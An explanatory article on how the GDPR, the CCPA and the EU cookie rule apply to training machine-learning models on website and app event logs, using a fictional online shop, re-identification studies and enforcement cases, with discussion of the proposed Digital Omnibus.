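# Training AI on real user-event records: what the GDPR and the CCPA require, and what synthetic data changes

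## What are user-event records, and which laws govern their use in training?

A user-event record is a log entry for one action a person takes on a website or app, such as a search, click, page view or purchase. Each record holds a time, an event type and details such as the product or page. A collection of these records is an event log, which researchers also call a clickstream. Companies have long used these logs to count visitors and find faults, and they now also train machine-learning models on them.

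Because the records describe real people, privacy law applies to much of this work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. California's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) the same year, and voters extended it in 2020. The CCPA was the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Neither law has a chapter on training models, so developers have to work out how the general rules on personal data apply to each log and how they use it.

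### One record, one session

Take Fernhill, a fictional online shop that sells household goods. It has its only offices in California and one million registered users, 600,000 of them in the EU and 400,000 in California. Its revenue is €80 million a year. It wants to train a model that predicts what a customer will buy next. At 30 events per user per month, its log grows by 360 million records a year. One of them looks like this:

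| Field | Value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | u_5830217 | A code for the customer's account |
| Timestamp | 14 Nov 2026, 20:41:07 | When the event happened |
| Event type | detail | The customer opened a product page |
| Product | kettle-4471 | The item on that page |
| Page address | /kettles/4471?q=quiet+kettle | The page, plus the search that led to it |
| IP address | 203.0.113.24 | The network address of the connection |
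| Device | Phone, Safari, German | Hardware type, browser and language setting |

Only some of these fields relate to kettles. The customer's phone sends the IP address and browser details with every request, and web servers commonly log them by default. The page address reveals the customer's search phrase. The user ID is a code, but Fernhill keeps a second table that matches each code to a name, an email address and a delivery address. This is one reason a coded log can still count as personal data.

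A single record is of little use for prediction. Developers mostly work with sessions, meaning the run of events from one visit:

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 20:40:12 | search | "quiet kettle" |
| 20:41:07 | detail | kettle-4471 |
| 20:42:55 | back | search results |
| 20:43:20 | detail | kettle-4502 |
| 20:46:02 | add | kettle-4502, to the cart |
| 20:47:31 | checkout | kettle-4502 |

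The time gaps between the rows also show that this customer spent 108 seconds on the first kettle before going back and 162 seconds on the second before adding it to the cart.

Real logs are messier than this. Some logging tools record only the actions that load a new page, while others capture individual mouse movements. *SIMTRACE* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from the e-commerce company Shopify and Columbia University cleaned shop logs before using them. The team mapped every raw event to one of nine actions. Five are specific to shopping (search, detail, add, remove, checkout) and four would fit any website (go to a page, go back, stay, end the session). They then replaced the user, store, session and product identifiers with codes from a keyed hash, a function that always gives the same code for the same input but that outsiders can't compute without a secret key.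 They reduced each product to a category and a price band. The finished record has eight fields and omits the IP address, page address and device.

Even a record this sparse supports a fair amount of inference. Lu and colleagues used each session's history to derive an intent and a five-part "persona" describing how price-sensitive the shopper is, how widely they browse, and how much attention they pay to luxury, durability and ethical sourcing.

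### What developers train on event logs

Fernhill's project is a standard one. To build training examples, it cuts each past session at some point, gives the model everything before the cut, and has the model estimate the probability that the customer will buy each product in the catalogue. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the product the customer actually bought. In the session above, the first four rows could be the input and kettle-4502 the right answer. Event logs are convenient training data largely because they already contain the outcome, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

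Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, learn from the same kind of sequence. Click prediction also needs a record of the items that a page displayed and the user ignored, because a model trained only on clicks cannot learn what people pass over. Fraud detection relies on labels that arrive later, when a cardholder disputes a payment. The IP address and device fields matter a good deal in fraud detection because they can show that an order came from an unfamiliar phone in an unfamiliar country, a warning sign that is absent from a product history.

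Two newer uses require more than a list of product codes, because the model has to learn which button a person pressed given what was on the screen. In the first, developers build simulated users, usually on top of large language models, that browse a site as a customer would. A shop can use them to test a redesigned page before real customers see it, or to rehearse an A/B test, in which a site shows two versions of a page to different groups and compares the results. In the second, developers train agents to operate websites by clicking, scrolling and typing. The dataset Lu and colleagues generated for such work pairs every action with a simplified copy of the page's code and a screenshot.

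Both the GDPR and the CCPA limit the data a company may use to what its purpose requires, so a model's purpose affects which data the company may use to train it. IP addresses, for example, are probably necessary for a fraud model but not for Fernhill's purchase model.

Training on public data could avoid the problem, and Lu and colleagues compare several free event logs. YOOCHOOSE, which is widely used in recommendation research, has about 9 million entries but records each action only as product identifiers. A dataset from the company Coveo has 203,000 entries and six types of action. Neither shows what the shopper saw. OPeRA, which researchers collected through a user study, preserves the pages and the detailed actions but has only 692 entries. Such studies are expensive to run and usually cover one platform.

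Another shop's product codes don't match Fernhill's catalogue, and habits that shoppers formed on another site's layout may not carry over to Fernhill's. Fernhill's own log is up to date and covers its own products, prices and customers. It is not clear that simulation can replace such a log either. Lu and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that language-model shoppers tend to complete a task plausibly, but that their individual steps still differ substantially from those of real users. Their own system starts from real logs to try to fix this. Small shops may also have too few visitors to produce a useful log.

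### Opposite defaults

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data. The regulation lists six, and the two that matter most for event logs are consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent where the processing is necessary for a lawful interest and people's rights do not override that interest. "Processing" includes collection, storage and training, so Fernhill needs a basis for building its model as well as for keeping the log.

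The CCPA, by contrast, mostly lets a business collect and use personal information without asking first, as long as it tells people what it collects and why, honours their requests, and stays within certain limits. Under those limits, as the California Privacy Protection Agency describes them, a business may use the information for purposes a consumer would reasonably expect, for other disclosed purposes compatible with those expectations, or for purposes the consumer has agreed to without being manipulated by the design of the page. Every use must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose.

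Californians can also opt out, mainly of the sale of their information and of its "sharing", which in this statute means passing it on for advertising based on a person's activity across different companies' services. This opt-out does not stop Fernhill from training its own model on its own log. A customer can ask Fernhill to delete her records, but there are exceptions, including one for internal uses that consumers would reasonably expect.

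### Whom the laws cover

The GDPR covers organisations of any size, including companies, charities, universities and most public bodies, with exceptions such as purely personal activity and police work. It applies to any organisation established in the EU, and to those outside that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Fernhill does both with its 600,000 European users, so it is covered despite having no European office. If its headquarters were in Dublin, the GDPR would also cover its Californian customers' data, because the law applies to an EU establishment wherever its customers are.

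The CCPA protects California residents, and it applies to for-profit businesses that operate in the state, decide why and how to process personal information, and meet at least one of three tests. The agency's current figures are:

- gross revenue of $26.625 million or more in the previous calendar year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
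- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing such information.

Fernhill easily meets the first test. The second requires a business to buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, not just hold it. A shop with $20 million in revenue and 400,000 Californian customers would fall outside the act if it never bought, sold or shared their data. Nonprofits and government agencies generally fall outside it too. A university laboratory that trains on shopping logs therefore usually has no duties as a "business" under the CCPA, but it has its own duties under the GDPR from the first identifiable record.

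The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process the data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Fernhill is a controller, and the cloud company that stores its log is a processor. If the cloud company decided to train its own product on the log, it would become a controller for that purpose and would need its own legal basis. The CCPA makes a similar distinction between a business and a service provider, which processes personal information under a contract with the business and has its own obligations.

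### Who enforces them, and what a breach can cost

Each EU country has an independent data protection authority. A company with a main establishment in the EU deals mainly with the authority there, but Fernhill has none, so it could face proceedings in any EU country where its customers live. The authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board, which also issues guidance. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches, including processing without a legal basis, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches, such as poor record-keeping, it is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Fernhill's maximum is therefore €20 million, since 4% of its revenue is only €3.2 million. Authorities can also order a company to stop processing or to erase data, and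 individuals can sue for compensation.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (also known as CalPrivacy) and the state's Attorney General enforce the CCPA. The law firm Orrick (2024) gives the maximum penalty as $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 for more serious violations. Under the statute, the higher maximum applies to violations that are intentional or involve people the business knows to be under 16. California adjusts these amounts for inflation every two years, and new figures take effect on 1 January 2027. The agency has until 15 January to post them, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

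In theory, one violation for each of Fernhill's 400,000 Californian users would bring penalties of more than $1 billion, but recent cases have ended in far smaller sums. On 10 November, the California Privacy Protection Agency announced that FedEx would pay a fine of close to $3 million (*Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). According to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*, the agency complained that FedEx shared website visitors' information with advertisers without telling them or letting them opt out. Twelve days earlier, the California Attorney General had announced a $1.8 million settlement with the ride-hailing company Lyft over allegations that its app offered no way to opt out of the sale of personal information (*Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026). Both cases concerned passing data to other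 companies, so they give little indication of how either enforcer would treat a model that a shop trained in-house.

Individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) lists damages of $107 to $799 per consumer per incident. The breach must involve particular kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers or an email address together with its password, so a leaked click log would not usually qualify.

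### The Digital Omnibus

EU law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive (the source of the EU's cookie rules) and other digital laws. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes its aim as cutting compliance costs for business. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. But the Council backed AI training on personal data under legitimate interest, with a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Final talks between the Council, the Parliament and the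 Commission cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl's report puts in February 2027. That date looks optimistic, given the number of proposed amendments and the divisions in the Parliament. In *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. None of the proposed GDPR changes is in force, so a developer training on European event logs today has to follow the existing text.

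## When does an event log count as personal data?

A log that keeps each person's events together is almost always personal data for the company that collected it, even if no row contains a name. The question is harder when the company removes the obvious identifiers or passes the log to somebody else. EU and California law both ask whether anyone could reasonably link the records to a person, but they differ on whose ability to make that link matters and on how much legal weight a promise not to try carries.

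### The GDPR test

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its examples of identifiers include identification numbers, location data and online identifiers. Fernhill's user ID is an identification number, and an IP address is an online identifier.

To be personal data, information must relate to a person. This is easy to show for an event log because each row describes something a person did. That person must also be identifiable. Under Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use some means, such as "singling out", to identify them, given the cost and time required and the technology available. A purely theoretical possibility of identification is not enough.

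The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July, define identifying someone broadly, as distinguishing them from other people in some context so that they can be treated differently. One example is an advertising company that receives page visits from several websites without names, email addresses or IP addresses. Each visit carries only a pseudonym derived from the visitor's device settings. The company uses these pseudonyms to recognise people across sites and choose their adverts, so the EDPB considers those people identifiable. On this reading, a recommender that shows different products to different account codes would also be using personal data, even if it never receives a name. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

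A company gains little by arguing that it doesn't want to know who its users are. The EDPB warns against relying on motive, which is hard to prove and may change, and notes that people can identify someone by accident.

### Breyer: when somebody else has the name

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the federal government because its websites logged visitors' IP addresses. His addresses were dynamic, meaning his internet provider assigned a new one each time he connected. The government could not tell from such an address who had visited, because only the provider could match it to a subscriber.

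In *Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the visitor identified. German law appeared to provide such means, because after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain the subscriber's details from the internet provider. The operator did not need to have ever done this. A means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

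The judgment interpreted the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but courts and regulators still apply its test. Under that test, Fernhill's visitors can be identifiable even if they never log in. A row with no user ID may still hold an IP address, and Fernhill could use legal channels much like those in the German case to identify the visitor.

### Why hashing a user ID does not make a log anonymous

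Suppose Fernhill drops the IP addresses and replaces u_5830217 with a hash, a string of characters computed from the ID. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, which the company keeps separately and protects. Recital 26 treats data that someone could attribute to a person by using that additional information as information about an identifiable person.

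A plain hash is easy to undo by guessing. Fernhill's IDs have seven digits, so there are only ten million possible IDs. Anyone who knows which hash function Fernhill used can hash them all and look for the match, which takes one graphics card well under a second. Hashed email addresses are open to the same attack because leaked lists supply plenty of guesses. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission made the same point in a 2024 post called *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*.

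A keyed hash, like the one Lu and colleagues applied to Shopify's logs, stops outsiders from guessing which customer is behind it, but Fernhill has the key. Even if Fernhill destroys the key, it can still identify the customer from its order table. The log contains a checkout for kettle-4502 at 20:47:31 on 14 November, and the order table has the same purchase next to a name and delivery address. Because the hash is the same on all of that customer's rows, this one match also reveals everything else they searched for and looked at.

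To get closer to anonymity, Fernhill would have to remove the common code, split long histories into pieces that nobody can rejoin, and blur the times and products. These changes would also remove much of what a purchase model learns from. Anonymising is itself processing of personal data, so, as the EDPB points out, it needs its own legal basis.

### EDPS v SRB: when a recipient gets only the codes

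Fernhill might instead keep its table of names and send the coded log to another organisation. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether coded data is still personal data for the organisation that receives it.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that handles failing banks. After the collapse of Banco Popular in 2017, it invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

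The EDPS (2025) argued on appeal that identification was reasonably possible because the SRB had kept the identifying information. The Court of Justice overturned the General Court's ruling and sent the case back, but it did not accept that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone. According to the Court's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymisation may in some circumstances prevent anyone but the controller from identifying the person, in which case the data are not personal for those others. The case fell under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

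Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) describes two demanding conditions. Deloitte must be unable to reverse the coding, and it must be unable to work out who wrote a comment by cross-checking it against other information. The second condition is much harder to meet for an event log than for a few paragraphs of opinion, because a year of dated searches and purchases offers many more points to compare with other sources.

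The SRB still lost on the issue that had prompted the complaints, its duty to tell people who would receive their data. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the Court of Justice of the EU assessed whether the SRB could identify people then. If Fernhill plans to give its coded log to a university laboratory, it has to tell its customers, even if nobody at the laboratory could identify any of them.

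In the EDPB's view, if the laboratory is reasonably likely to pass the log to a company that may be able to identify the customers, the data become personal for the laboratory as well. A contract clause forbidding re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equal to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore a contract.

### Processors and the proposed Article 25a

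In the EDPB's view, an organisation that works on a controller's behalf has to judge whether data is personal from the controller's position, because otherwise controllers could escape the GDPR by hiring contractors. So if Fernhill sent coded logs to a cloud company to train the model there, it could not rely on the ruling to argue that the cloud company holds no personal data. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the agency is also handling personal data and has a processor's duties.

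The Council wants to write a similar rule into the GDPR. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the negotiating position of 21 October, a new Article 25a would provide that:

- pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person behind them;
- if that third party passes them to someone who can, this is again processing of personal data;
- anyone processing on another's behalf always remains within the GDPR.

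This stays close to the case law. The Commission's rejected amendment to the definition went further. Under it, information would not have become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. White reports that the EDPB and the EDPS both opposed the amendment. The Council dealt with onward transfers directly. In the Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the presidency added a paragraph on passing coded data to someone who can identify the people in them. The article was then numbered 29a and appears to be the same provision.

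Article 25a would leave the EDPB to explain what adequate pseudonymisation looks like in practice. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, published in June, Barczentewicz (2026) objected that the Council was giving more power over interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. His objection has some merit for event logs, because Article 25a repeats the general test but does not settle how sparse a clickstream must be before a recipient can treat it as anonymous.

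### The California definition

The CCPA defines personal information as information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly. Several of the statute's many examples closely describe the contents of event logs. They include internet activity, such as browsing history, search history and a consumer's interaction with a website, application or advertisement. They also include records of products that a consumer bought or considered, which covers products viewed but not bought.

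A log that uses codes instead of names can still be personal information under the CCPA. The law's definition of a unique identifier includes customer numbers, cookies, IP addresses and "unique pseudonyms", provided they can be used to recognise a consumer or device over time and across services. Personal information also includes data about households, so a log from a tablet that a family shares can qualify even if nobody knows which member was shopping.

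The list also includes inferences that a business draws from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or attitudes. The California Attorney General confirmed in a 2022 opinion that these include inferences a business generates internally, and that consumers can ask to see them. If Fernhill attached a label such as "price-sensitive" to a customer's account, the label itself would be personal information.

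The CCPA excludes two kinds of data. The first is aggregate information, such as the number of people who viewed kettle-4471 in November. The second is deidentified information, which nobody could reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer something about one. That test alone is not sufficient. A business holding the data must also:

- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate them with a consumer or household;
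- publicly commit to keeping them deidentified and not trying to reidentify them, except to test its own methods;
- bind every recipient by contract to the same requirements.

Promises therefore matter more under the CCPA than under the GDPR. California makes them a condition of the exemption, so if two companies held identical files, only the one that had made the promises would be exempt. Under the GDPR, anonymity depends on what a holder could realistically do to identify people, and a public promise adds little. Fernhill's hashed log would probably fail both tests while Fernhill still holds the order table. If the key and most of the detail were removed, the log might qualify as deidentified in a contractor's hands in California but remain personal data in Europe, where the contractor would be a processor.

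### How few events single out one shopper

Both tests depend on how easily someone could pick a person out of a log. As a rough illustration, suppose that one million users each interact with 50 products chosen at random from a catalogue of 10,000. An observer knows a few of the products that one user interacted with, perhaps from reviews she posted under her own name. How many other users interacted with all of those products?

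The chance that any other user has interacted with a given product is 50 in 10,000, or 1 in 200. For *k* known products, the expected number of other matching users is roughly 1,000,000 × (1/200)^*k*.

| Products known | Other users expected to match | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 25 | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.125 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 99.9% |

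So knowing two products narrows the search to the user and about 25 others, and knowing a third usually singles her out. Anyone who makes that match also learns the other 47 products in her record.

Real shoppers don't choose at random, and popular products change the result a good deal. Suppose 100 bestsellers each attract 200,000 of the million users, while the average stays at 50 products per user. Someone who knows three of the bestsellers a user chose still has about 8,000 other candidates on average, and would need to know nine to bring that number below one. But the remaining 9,900 products now attract only about 3,000 users each. Knowing three of those leaves an average of 0.03 other users, so they identify a person better than three products do in the random case.

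Products that people buy together also reveal less. If 40% of the 5,000 people who looked at a certain kettle also looked at a descaler, knowing that someone looked at both leaves about 2,000 candidates rather than 25. Dates narrow the candidates further. If the 5,000 users of an ordinary product are spread evenly over a year, only about 14 of them looked at it on any given day. Two products with their dates are then almost always enough to single out one person, assuming the two choices are independent.

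### What researchers found in real records

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this on film ratings in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). Netflix had released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a public competition, with numbers in place of names. They assumed an attacker who knows a few of a subscriber's ratings and roughly when they were given. Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films, because fewer subscribers share them. Without any dates, eight ratings, six of them correct, still singled out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

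In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues analysed 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location to the nearest antenna and hour. Four random points of place and time were enough to distinguish 95% of people. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), they analysed three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. Four purchases, known only by shop and day, singled out 90% of people, and knowing the approximate price raised the risk of re-identification further. Making the shops, dates and prices less precise gave little protection.

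*Why We Still Can't Browse in Peace* (Bird, Segall and Lopatka, 2020) is the study whose data most closely resembles a clickstream. The researchers collected two weeks of browsing from about 52,000 Firefox users and reduced each history to the set of websites visited. Of the 48,919 distinct profiles, 99% belonged to only one user. They then tested whether a profile from one period could be used to find the same person in another, which is harder because people's habits have to be stable as well as distinctive. This worked for about half of the users who had visited at least 50 different sites, and for over 80% of those who had visited 150 or more.

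### Being unique is not the same as being named

These percentages are not rates of actual re-identification, as critics point out. De Montjoye and colleagues did not put names to the phone users or the cardholders. To do that, an attacker would need a second source that names the same people and records some of the same events. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried this by comparing the Netflix data with a sample of about 50 users of the film site IMDb, and found two strong matches. Two in 50 is not a success rate either, because the sample was small and only some of those users would have been in the Netflix data.

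A person whose record is unique in a dataset may still have a record similar to those of people outside it. Netflix had released less than a tenth of its data, so a record that fits someone well could in principle belong to a similar subscriber, with the person's own record missing from the release. Narayanan and Shmatikov partly addressed this by accepting a match only if the best record fit much better than the second-best. Viewing histories differ so much that a stranger's rarely comes close. The objection is stronger for short or coarse records, because many of them are nearly identical.

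Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2016) also objected to the card study in *Science*, arguing that well-established techniques could have anonymised the data. The experiments show that removing names from detailed histories protects people poorly, but not that every anonymisation method fails.

Sometimes the events in a log are enough to identify a person without a second dataset. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, labelling each user with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* read the searches of user 4417749, which included local services and people with the surname Arnold, and traced them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Fernhill's search phrases carry the same risk if customers type in names or addresses.

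The legal significance of the difference between being unique and being named is still disputed. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes the disagreement over online identifiers. Some participants asked the EDPB to reconsider singling out as a criterion, while others insisted that an identifier is inherently personal data if it lets a company target an individual.

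The EDPB's draft takes a middle course. It proposes that data can safely be treated as anonymous if they meet three criteria: they contain no unique combination of values belonging to one person, nobody can link them to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from them. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the holder must examine whether someone could actually be identified. The EDPB would also apply the inference criterion to trained models and synthetic data. The draft treats everything known to relate to one person as a single record, so a record in Fernhill's hashed log is a customer's entire history, and almost every such history will be unique.

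An observer can also learn a lot about people without identifying them. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a newer kind of event log, the trace an AI agent leaves when it uses outside services on someone's behalf. The researchers invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each and had an agent carry out a travel, health, shopping and career-learning task for each user, which produced 67,950 calls to real tools. Four language models then guessed the attributes from the calls alone, without seeing the conversations.

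The models got 26.25% of the attributes right, against 17.97% when they guessed without a trace. Linking a user's four tasks raised the figure to 32.77%. Most of the useful evidence came from what the agent sent to the tools and got back, and much less came from which tools it used and in what order. Only 35 of 16,000 answers about highly specific identifiers were correct. Duan and colleagues wrote the tasks to fit the invented profiles, so the gain over guessing could be larger or smaller with real users. Still, a company that drew such conclusions about a customer it could identify would hold personal information under the CCPA, whose definition of inferences does not require them to be correct.

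## When does EU law require consent to record events on a device?

A company that collects events from phones and browsers in the EU must first comply with Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, better known as the cookie rule, and then with the GDPR. Article 5(3) requires the user's consent before anyone stores information on a device or reads information already there, with two exceptions. The first covers storage or access whose only purpose is to transmit a communication. The second, which matters more to a shop, covers storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

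Each member state has written the directive into its own law. Germany's version covers any company that offers goods or services on the German market, so Fernhill has to follow it despite having no office there.

The consent must meet the GDPR's standard. The user must give it freely, for a specific purpose, after receiving clear information, and by a positive act. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. The Court also held that Article 5(3) protects any information on a device, whether or not it is personal data. Fernhill therefore can't avoid asking for consent by using random visitor numbers or anonymizing its log later.

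### Cookies, scripts and app code

The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) explain which techniques count as storing or reading. The EDPB issued a final version in October 2024 with minimal changes, according to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023).

Cookies are the simplest case. When a customer first opens Fernhill's site, an analytics cookie stores a visitor number in her browser, and the browser returns that number with every later request. Fernhill has both stored and read information on her device, so it needs her consent. A cookie that stores the contents of her cart works in the same way, but she can't use the cart without it, so it is exempt from the consent requirement.

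Much of a detailed event log comes from scripts, small programs that run inside the page. A script can detect that the customer has scrolled, moved the mouse or pressed the back button, and report this to the server. The EDPB treats the report as access to the device because the company's code instructed the browser to send it. This applies even if the script itself produced the information a moment earlier, since the EDPB sets no minimum storage time and counts a device's working memory as storage.

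TMCA's *Guidance from European Data Protection Board Requires Consent for Tracking* concludes that the consent requirement almost certainly covers Google Analytics and the tracking code in phone apps. Reading an identifier that the manufacturer put on the device also requires consent, even if the company reading it stored nothing there. Hashing an email address on the phone before sending it does not remove the need for consent.

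Article 5(3) does not cover information that an app uses only on the device. But the EDPB says that it may apply once the information "or any derivation of this information" leaves the device. In federated learning, each phone trains on its own data and sends back only model updates. An update computed from someone's clicks looks like a derivation, so federated learning may still require consent even if it reduces the privacy risk.

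The guidelines are not binding, but Mondaq's *Developments in Data Protection Law* notes that they significantly influence regulators and courts. The other Mondaq article calls the EDPB's reading very wide and warns of unintended consequences. This concern is fair because browsers send some information with every request, as web protocols require. If receiving that information counts as reading a device, almost any use of the web depends on one of the two exceptions.

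### Events that only the server records

Some events reach a company without any tracking code. When a customer opens a product page, her browser requests it from the server, which can record the time and the address of the page. When she checks out, she sends Fernhill her order. Fernhill does not access information stored on her device in either case, so recording these events generally falls outside Article 5(3).

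In the session described earlier, a server-only log could miss the customer's return to her search results between viewing the two kettles, because browsers often redraw the previous page from memory without contacting the server. Fernhill would then see only the two product pages, 133 seconds apart, and could not tell that she spent 108 seconds on the first kettle and 25 on the search results.

| Record | How Fernhill gets it | Is consent necessary under Article 5(3)? |
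|---|---|---|
| Order for kettle-4502 | The customer submits it | No |
| Product page request | The browser asks the server for the page | Generally no, though the IP address is disputed |
| Cart contents | A cookie connects the browser to its cart | No, if the cookie serves only the cart |
| Visitor number for analytics | A cookie stores it and the browser returns it | Yes |
| Back button, scrolling, mouse movements | A script reports them | Yes |
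| Phone's advertising identifier | Code in the app reads it | Yes |

Whether Article 5(3) covers IP addresses is disputed. The EDPB thinks it could apply to tracking by IP address alone, if the address originates from the user's own equipment. Some internet providers put many subscribers behind one shared address, which would not meet this condition, but a website usually can't tell whether an address is shared. The EDPB expects a company to comply unless it can be sure that the address doesn't come from the user's equipment. Fernhill can avoid the problem by leaving the IP address out of the log, because its purchase model doesn't need it.

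Login cookies are a harder case because Fernhill needs one to keep a customer signed in but can also use it to link each page request to her account. In 2012 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took the view that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from consent only if each purpose is exempt. A strict regulator could therefore object if Fernhill also used the login cookie to assemble sessions for training. Fernhill could reply that it reads the cookie only to run the account and that the log is a by-product on its own server. Completed orders are the safest training data because the customer supplies her identity with the order.

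### Why this rule comes before the GDPR

A 2019 EDPB opinion explains how the two laws apply together. Article 5(3) governs the storing or reading, and for that step a company cannot choose among the GDPR's six legal bases. Any later use of the personal data, including training, needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

Suppose a customer clicks "reject" but Fernhill's script still sends the company a record of her scrolling. Fernhill can't justify using those events by claiming a legitimate interest in building a better model, because it should never have received them. Asking for her consent a month later doesn't help either, because consent must come before the recording. The data were therefore obtained unlawfully before training began, and under the GDPR people can demand that a company erase data it has processed unlawfully.

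Even a valid "accept" may not cover model training. If the banner mentioned only visitor statistics, the customer did not agree to let Fernhill train a purchase model. Fernhill would benefit from storing each event with the consent that applied at the time, so that it can leave out the events it has no permission to use. Without that record, those events are much harder to identify later.

The Digital Omnibus would not obviously change this. A recital in the Council's draft of 21 May 2026 would let AI developers rely on legitimate interest "except where other Union or national laws explicitly require consent", as Article 5(3) does.

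### Fines for tracking without valid consent

In September 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the Irish subsidiary of the online fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Its investigators found that Shein's French site placed advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived, before they had made any choice. If visitors clicked to reject all cookies, the site still placed new ones and kept reading existing ones. The CNIL also found that the banners gave too little information about the cookies' purposes. In setting the fine, it took account of the site's roughly 12 million monthly visitors in France. Shein called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

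Two months later the CNIL fined the publisher Condé Nast €750,000 over the website of *Vanity Fair* in France. The site had likewise placed cookies before visitors made a choice and had not properly respected refusals. It had also described some cookies as "strictly necessary" without usefully explaining what they were for, so the label alone is not a defence.

An event log that Shein built from those cookies would have contained the behaviour of people who had expressly refused them, though neither case was about AI training.

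Cookie cases also fall outside the GDPR system in which the authority in a company's home country takes the lead, so the French authority could fine an Irish company directly. Penalties vary between countries. Germany caps fines for breaking its cookie rule at €300,000, a small fraction of what Shein faced in France.

### The Council's six exemptions

The Commission wanted to move much of the cookie rule into the GDPR and make websites respect choices that users set once in their browsers. The Council's October position drops both ideas and rewrites Article 5(3) instead. Consent would remain the general rule, with a closed list of six purposes that do not require it. As Cornelißen summarises them, they are:

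- transmitting a communication;
- providing a service that the user explicitly asked for, including its functions;
- measuring a site's own audience;
- measuring the audience of media services, with pseudonymised data and no tracking beyond the service;
- keeping the service or the device technically secure;
- measuring adverts chosen only to match the content on screen, without profiling or data from other sites.

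Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, reports that the Commission would have allowed access that was "necessary" for a listed purpose, while the Council would require it to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" that purpose. The Council would also permit later processing of the personal data only for the same purpose, so a company could not collect events under one exemption and then reuse them for a different purpose, such as training AI.

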